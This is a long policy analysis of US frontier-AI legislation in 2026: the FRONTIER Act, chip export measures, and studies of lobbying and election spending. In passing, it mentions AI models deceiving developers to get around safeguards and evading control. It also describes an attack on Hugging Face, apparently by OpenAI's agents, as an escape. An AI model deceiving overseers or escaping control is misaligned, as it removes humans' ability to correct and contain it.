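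When Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on December 1, he had not said whether he supported a new committee. His spokeswoman said in November that he was working closely with the incoming committee heads to "develop an ambitious AI agenda". That suggests he would leave the drafting to them, but it does not rule out a coordinating panel.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Whoever writes the Senate's bill will have to reconcile it with a House bill, and the leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23 as the safety portion of their June draft. According to their announcement on Capitol Releases, they had spent seven weeks revising that draft, partly to narrow its effect on state laws.

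The bill sorts developers by how much computing power they use and then by how much money they make and spend. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the July version.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
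| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly outside audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | Retain a licensed outside organization for continuous assessment |

The money thresholds exempt a startup from the heaviest duties even if it trains a very capable model. They would also exempt a developer that found a cheap way to build a dangerous one. According to the summary, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise the thresholds but not lower them to cover such a developer.

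#### Incident reports

A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have contributed by giving weapons assistance that is not otherwise publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

The July attack on Hugging Face almost certainly fell short of that. But the duty to report "critical safety incidents" is wider. These include loss of control, theft of a model's weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the attack once it knew about it, but only after the escape had happened. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the bill, wanted to add language on containing AI systems and pressed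 for a September markup, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

#### Outside evaluation

The under secretary would license "independent verification organizations", which could access a very large developer's unredacted records at any time. Each organization would judge whether the developer had reduced the risk enough for the model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh it.

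That is a permissive standard. A company that expects its model to cure several cancers could argue that the benefits outweigh even a noticeable chance of a pandemic, and both the benefits and the risk are hard to measure. The developer would also choose its verifier and presumably pay it, so a strict verifier might lose customers to a lenient one. The sponsors anticipated this and ordered a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model of oversight, sees competition among verifiers as a strength because they can improve their methods and the government can revoke the license of a verifier that does poor work.

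#### Orders to stop

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. If time allowed, the developer would first get a chance to correct the problem. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

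This would give the government more power than most of the Senate's proposals. Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill would not let the government block a model that fails its tests, and the Romney group's 2024 bill did not cover models used only inside the company. But the secretary could not act until a catastrophe was present or impending. Fathom, which supports the bill, asked for tools to make companies close safety gaps earlier. The bill would also make these orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If a commerce secretary sympathetic to the industry declined to issue one, no other agency could restrict the model on those grounds.

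### Trahan's revision and the Senate's 60 votes

The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill narrowed the override to new duties on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It left alone general laws, protections for minors, and rules for people who use AI. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected, and added that whistleblowers would have nowhere to report violations.

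On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would turn the clause into a federal floor. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, wrote that it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to help build its successors. Hickenlooper had wanted the Senate to consider banning this use of AI. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not released the full text as of November 29.

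In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. A vote on an agreed text looked unlikely after its two authors disagreed over state law, and the bill expires when this Congress ends. In January, Democrats will have enough House seats to pass Trahan's version without Republican votes. One new member, Scott Wiener, wrote several of California's AI laws as a state legislator and is unlikely to want to weaken them.

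Trahan's bill would let states set stricter rules than its federal floor, which may make it easier to pass in the House and harder to pass in the Senate, where Cruz cited the patchwork of state laws when he blocked Mark Warner's bill. States may also pass more of these stricter rules, since Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. Companies that want one national rulebook would have to answer to a new federal regulator and still follow state rules.

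The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated in 2025 that the industry's alternative, overriding state AI laws, would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Roughly $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which he assumed the state laws were holding back. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it can't show what a company would save by filing one safety report instead of three.

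The three-year limit in the June draft suggests a possible compromise. Congress could override state frontier laws for a fixed period, then let states regulate again if it failed to renew the federal standard. A weak federal law would then be less of a risk for Democrats, but a company planning a decade of investment would have less certainty.

### Chips in the defense bill

Members trying to legislate before January turned to the fiscal 2027 defense bill. The version the House passed on July 22 would set up a program to record and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House Armed Services Committee had also included a framework for putting AI models onto Pentagon systems faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After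 Marathon Markup*. As of November 23, a proposed Senate amendment would have banned exports of some of the most powerful chips to countries including China. The House version had no comparable limits on chip exports.

Eastland reported on December 4, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that negotiators had then agreed to add three bills to the final package, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval on December 3. The negotiators had not yet published the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it.

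- The AI OVERWATCH Act, as its House sponsors introduced it, would give Congress at least 30 days' notice of certain licenses to sell advanced chips to China, so that it could block them. A revised version that circulated in November would ban sales of the most advanced chips permanently, along with remote access to them.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking for advanced chips.
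- The MATCH Act would restrict China's access to the equipment that makes chips, and would press allied countries to stop servicing Chinese machines.

The two versions of the first bill would give the president very different power over sales. Under one version, Congress could block a license only by enacting a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so a president who wanted a sale could usually have it. Under the other, a permanent ban, he would need a new law to allow the sale.

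*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that supporters were already trying to add these three measures to the defense bill in July. Their prospects improved after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted in November to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer accused of helping to get restricted chips to China. US officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang said he never believed she was a spy and that Nvidia had obeyed the law. He resigned, but the board reinstated him after Trump intervened, which gave members of both parties another reason to take export decisions away from the administration. John Thune called new limits very likely, and Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding them. AI safety bills had lacked this backing from leadership.

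Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought Trump would have to sign a defense bill that contained the chip measures because he wanted the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). He said this before Scott's approval became public. The best argument against the measures is that keeping Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese rival Huawei a protected market in which to improve. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* credits this argument to Huang.

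None of the three bills addresses frontier safety directly. They would affect who can obtain the hardware to train a powerful model, but American developers would have no new duty to test the models they build. The Pentagon's incident program might reveal failures in commercial models, but only in systems the department develops, buys or uses. The location tracking comes closest to something a safety advocate requested. In 2023, Malo Bourgon asked senators for a registry of advanced chips as a first step toward enforcing an international halt. The sponsors want to catch smugglers, but knowing where its most powerful chips are would also help a government verify such a halt.

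### Senators' plans for January

Sanders said in a floor speech in the first week of December that the country should treat AI development as a national emergency. He plans to reintroduce his ban on superintelligence, now S. 5493. According to Landes, its temporary pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. As a committee chair, Sanders could hold hearings on AI and jobs whenever he liked. He would have less control over the ban, because a bill to stop technology companies from building something would more naturally go to the Commerce Committee, as his data-center moratorium did.

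He will have at least one ally among the new senators. Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, campaigned on a framework that would create an independent safety agency and ban both superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable successors.

Maria Cantwell, who as the senior Democrat on Commerce would normally take over from Cruz, has proposed less drastic measures. Her framework would require developers to report promptly if they lost control of an autonomous agent, found dangerous hacking abilities or had a critical safeguard fail. Hickenlooper lists outside evaluation first among his priorities. Both ideas are also in the FRONTIER Act. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. Those are probably the easiest parts of a frontier bill to pass, but a company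 could comply with both and still release its model as planned.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. A bill that did so might be signed, but it would let Congress claim to have regulated AI without addressing catastrophic risk. Supporters of frontier rules would have to insist on adding them, which would raise the chance of a veto.

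Investigations need neither 60 votes nor Trump's signature. Schumer has promised an investigation into Nvidia's leadership and the administration, and Ed Markey joked on election night that Democrats would have to "plant new forests" to print all the subpoenas. Democrats and outside groups also want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A committee that obtained OpenAI's internal records on the Hugging Face attack could learn why the company took a week to connect the attack to its own agents. Senators would need to know that before they set a reporting deadline.

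## Whether briefings and money change what senators do

None of the Senate's bills to regulate frontier developers has become law, but most bills of any kind fail. In field experiments, a staff briefing led more members of a state legislature to cosponsor bills, and campaign donors got meetings with more senior people in the US House. Those experiments did not include senators. Groups on both sides of AI regulation spent more than $110 million on the 2026 elections, and both sides have had wins and losses.

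### How often any bill becomes law

The Congress that ended in January 2025 enacted 275 of the 19,315 measures its members introduced, or 1.4 percent, according to LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*. The rate for bills alone is probably a little higher, because the total seems to include resolutions that cannot become law. By June 2026 the next Congress had enacted 101 of 16,767 measures, or 0.6 percent, but many laws pass late in a term. Legis1, a site that tracks legislation, noted that Congresses since 2003 had nearly doubled the number of laws they had enacted between that point and the end of the term.

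Both counts are low by historical standards. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) reported an average of more than 380 laws per Congress since 1989 and attributed much of the shortfall in 2023 and 2024 to divided party control. That explanation doesn't apply to 2025 and 2026, when Republicans held both chambers and the White House.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 25 federal AI laws from 2016 through 2025, the most of any G20 country. An earlier edition counted 181 AI bills that members of Congress proposed in 2023. If those bills became law at the general rate of 1.4 percent, they would produce two or three laws. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reports that members proposed still more in 2024, but the number that passed stayed low.

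Bills on frontier safety are a small part of these totals, so at average rates all of them would be likely to fail. If senators introduced twelve such bills in one Congress, each with an independent 1.4 percent chance of success, all twelve would fail about 84 percent of the time. Sponsors also introduce matching bills in both chambers and reintroduce old ones, so the number of failed bills exceeds the number of distinct proposals.

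But the average is a low standard for some AI bills, because it includes proposals that nobody expects to pass, such as bills to abolish the Internal Revenue Service or the Department of Education. A bill that the majority leader helps to negotiate, as John Thune did in September 2026, should have a far better chance than the average bill. The base rate therefore explains why so many AI bills failed, but not why the few with powerful sponsors also stalled.

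The count of laws can also understate how much Congress has legislated on AI. Stanford HAI counts a large bill once, no matter how many AI provisions it contains, and the fiscal 2026 defense act had nearly two dozen. State legislatures, which rarely face anything like the Senate's 60-vote hurdle, passed 150 AI laws in 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2020.

### What happened when someone briefed a legislator

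*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) tested whether policy briefings change what legislators support. The experiment covered 76 legislators in the lower house of an unnamed state and 16 bills to help veterans. Zelizer picked four of the bills at random for each legislator. A staff member from the legislature's bipartisan veterans caucus then met the legislator alone and explained what problem each of the four bills addressed, what it would change and what it would cost. The staff member told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

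The comparison covered 1,216 pairs of a legislator and a bill, 304 with a briefing and 912 without. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they had heard about in a briefing and 8.1 percent of the others. The first rate is more than 60 percent higher, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

One of the bills had a drafting error, and the briefing on it was critical of the bill. In the published version, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer reported that legislators who got that briefing were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it, so they were responding to what they heard, not just to the attention. He also found that briefings mostly persuaded legislators who were already inclined to agree, and not those who were unlikely to support a bill.

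The messenger also mattered. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports an experiment in which a caucus staff member gave information to some legislators and a disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans' causes gave the same information to others. The staff member raised support by about four points. The veteran had no detectable effect, although he knew the legislature well and met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list. In three more experiments, in a northern state, lobbyists for colleges emailed research to legislators and asked them to post support on Twitter, also with no detectable effect. The last of these is weak evidence, because no legislator in either group posted anything.

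Camp and colleagues also describe an experiment by other researchers in which lobbying changed legislators' positions if the lobbyist took a legislator's aide to dinner, but not if they met in the capitol building. A lobbyist's relationships may therefore influence legislators more than information alone.

Only one of these experiments concerned AI. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails contained expert information, some told a story, and the rest only described the think tank. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. According to the Living Library, "engagement"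 meant clicking on a fact sheet or story, or signing up for or attending a webinar. These actions don't show whether an office would support an AI bill.

#### Would senators respond in the same way?

The legislators Zelizer studied were unusually short of information. They worked part time with few staff, their chamber had no committee on veterans, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented a veterans' group. A US senator works full time, has specialist staff and hears from many sides on AI, so one more briefing should have less effect on what a senator does.

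However, Chuck Schumer justified his 2023 forums by saying that Congress had almost no experience with AI, so senators may have been more like Zelizer's legislators on AI than on taxes or defense. The bigger difference is political opposition. Only one of the veterans bills drew any votes against it on the floor, whereas a frontier bill has opponents in the industry and the White House, so a senator can understand it fully and still vote against it.

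Even if the effect carried over in full, it would raise the number of cosponsors only from eight to thirteen or fourteen, far short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. If the extra cosponsors were already sympathetic, the briefing would have won over few of the opponents whose votes a sponsor needs.

Senators might still spread the effect among themselves. In later experiments, Zelizer found that legislators took many of their positions from trusted colleagues, and that briefings and these cues reinforced each other. An advocate with limited time might achieve more by meeting one respected Republican than ten Democrats who already agree.

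### What donors get

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman tested whether donors get better access. In the summer of 2013 a liberal group, CREDO Action, asked 191 House offices, all of one party, for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone who wanted to attend had given money to a campaign. The group told a random third of the offices that the visitors were "active political donors" and told the rest that they were "concerned constituents".

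Offices told that they would be meeting donors offered the member of Congress or the chief of staff 12.5 percent of the time (about eight of 64 offices), compared with 2.4 percent for the other offices (about three of 127). The difference is striking but comes from few meetings. Donors were no more likely to get a meeting, since about half the offices in each group agreed to one, but people not identified as donors mostly saw junior staff.

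The experiment measured access and provided little evidence about votes. Only nine House members cosponsored the bill during the study. The share who did was the same in each group, and some of the nine had never answered the request.

Senators usually have more constituents and fuller calendars than House members, so the advantage of being a donor could be at least as large in the Senate. The finding is harder to apply to the heads of AI companies. Sam Altman could get a meeting with most senators without donating, because they want to know what OpenAI is building. The finding may matter more for people senators have no other reason to meet, such as a safety researcher at a small nonprofit or an investor in a startup.

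### How experts get to senators

Public testimony is the easiest channel to measure. Stanford HAI counted five witnesses on AI across both chambers in 2017 and 102 in 2025. It reports that industry's share nearly tripled, from 13 percent to 37 percent in 2025, while academia's fell to 15 percent. The 13 percent can't be for 2017, since 13 percent of five witnesses is less than one person.

Advocacy groups also approach senators directly, as the Future of Life Institute does with its guide for congressional staff. Senators may listen to these groups without doing what they ask. MIRI, for example, could not get loss of control included in Mitt Romney's 2024 bill.

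Company executives also have a mixed record of influencing senators. Bernie Sanders proposed his ban on superintelligence after meeting Altman, and the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws failed even though Microsoft and Meta lobbied for it. But failed campaigns are easier to see than successful ones, because there may be nothing to report when a company persuades a senator not to introduce a bill.

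Official lobbying reports offer limited evidence because companies need not name the senators they contacted or divide their spending by subject. Each quarter, they must disclose what they spent, which subjects they raised and whether they contacted the Senate. Microsoft's total mixes AI with taxes and government contracts, so any single figure for "AI lobbying" is an estimate. The figure is clearer for a company that works only on AI, such as OpenAI, which reported $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023.

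#### The dispute over Horizon fellows

Outside organizations also pay for specialists, called fellows, to work in congressional offices, usually for about a year. Scientific societies have done this since the 1970s. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, was funding AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Most of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

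Critics argued that these fellows would steer Congress toward speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which might gain from licensing rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Horizon replied that it did not direct its fellows' work and that its funder did not choose or place them.

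The experiments partly support the critics. Camp and colleagues found that legislators trusted a staff member more than an outside advocate with the same information, and a fellow works as a staff member. Whoever pays for fellows may influence which experts enter the office, even without giving them instructions. The hiring office can limit this, since it decides whom to accept and what work to assign.

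There is less evidence that fellows changed what the Senate produced. Seven months after the report, Schumer's working group published a roadmap that proposed no binding rules on extreme risk. A successful campaign to put catastrophic risk first would presumably have achieved more, though nobody knows what the roadmap would have contained without the fellows.

### What the 2026 election money bought

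Much larger sums went into elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, described the two main networks. Leading the Future wants federal AI rules in place of state ones. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to help candidates who want to regulate AI. Meta started its own super PAC, partly to oppose state regulation.

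The fundraising totals in the table come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and the spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half |
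| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's House primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of the candidates it backed held safe seats. The two networks put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). They concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and an unknown candidate gains more from advertising.

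The Bores race was the clearest contest between Public First and its rival. Bores had written New York's AI safety law, and he lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as the rival. OpenAI employees objected so strongly to his defeat that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to the winning side, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give to it again.

Leading the Future suffered its most expensive loss in a Senate race. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that it and a closely linked committee spent up to $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reported that the network had also pledged $2 million for Senate primaries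 in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma. Its opponents also had losses. Several Republicans backed by Public First lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million against two House candidates, one from each party, and both candidates lost.

Winners do not always vote as their backers hope. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". After the network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's incoming governor, he supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. The ads may be one reason. An early one for a Texas Republican praised his support for "promoting American technology investment" but never mentioned AI, so he could not learn what voters wanted on AI from their response to it.

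The money may have more effect on politicians it is never spent on. A senator who saw $8 million spent to defeat one state legislator might quietly drop a bill. Kalla and Broockman compare studies that look only at donations to a police force that counts guns in robberies only when they are fired, and so misses the ones used as threats. But Alex Jacquez of the advocacy group Groundwork Collective expects members to fear voters more than the industry's spending. The exit polls support his view, though he was speaking days after an election that had gone his way.

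Spending can also work better for a bill's opponents than for its supporters. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. His side needs only 41 senators to stop a bill that comes to a cloture vote.

### Why a briefing and a bill can coincide

On the day of Sanders's briefing, John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his kill-switch bill, but he had planned the request beforehand. Senators who already worry about AI are more likely both to accept an invitation to hear Geoffrey Hinton and to write a bill. The attack on Hugging Face gave them a reason to do both at once.

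The same problem arises with money. Leading the Future supported Jay Obernolte before his June 2026 primary, and that month he released a draft that would have overridden some state AI laws. The network wanted that policy, but it had chosen him because of his existing record on AI, so its support may not have changed the draft.

The lack of a correlation can also mislead. If donors give to doubters instead of allies, the recipients may look no friendlier than other senators even though the money made them friendlier than they were. Random assignment solves both problems because neither the senator nor the donor decides who gets what.

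An advocacy group could run such a test in the Senate. Most groups cannot brief every office at once, so one could brief a randomly chosen half of the senators first and compare cosponsorship before briefing the rest. One bill would not be enough to reliably detect an effect of the size Zelizer found. About seven of the 50 briefed senators would cosponsor it, compared with about four of the other 50, and chance could easily produce that gap. Sixteen bills would give 1,600 senator-bill pairs and a reasonable prospect of detecting the effect, but there are seldom that many serious frontier AI bills at one time. Senators also talk to each other, so those not yet briefed might hear the argument from a colleague.

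Without an experiment, researchers could still learn from a dated record of briefings showing who spoke and which senators were invited, accepted and attended. They would also need each senator's prior position and the dates of early drafts, which offices rarely publish. The most useful comparison might be between senators who attended and those who accepted but missed the session because of a floor vote. Both groups were interested enough to accept, so comparing them would remove much of the difference in prior concern.
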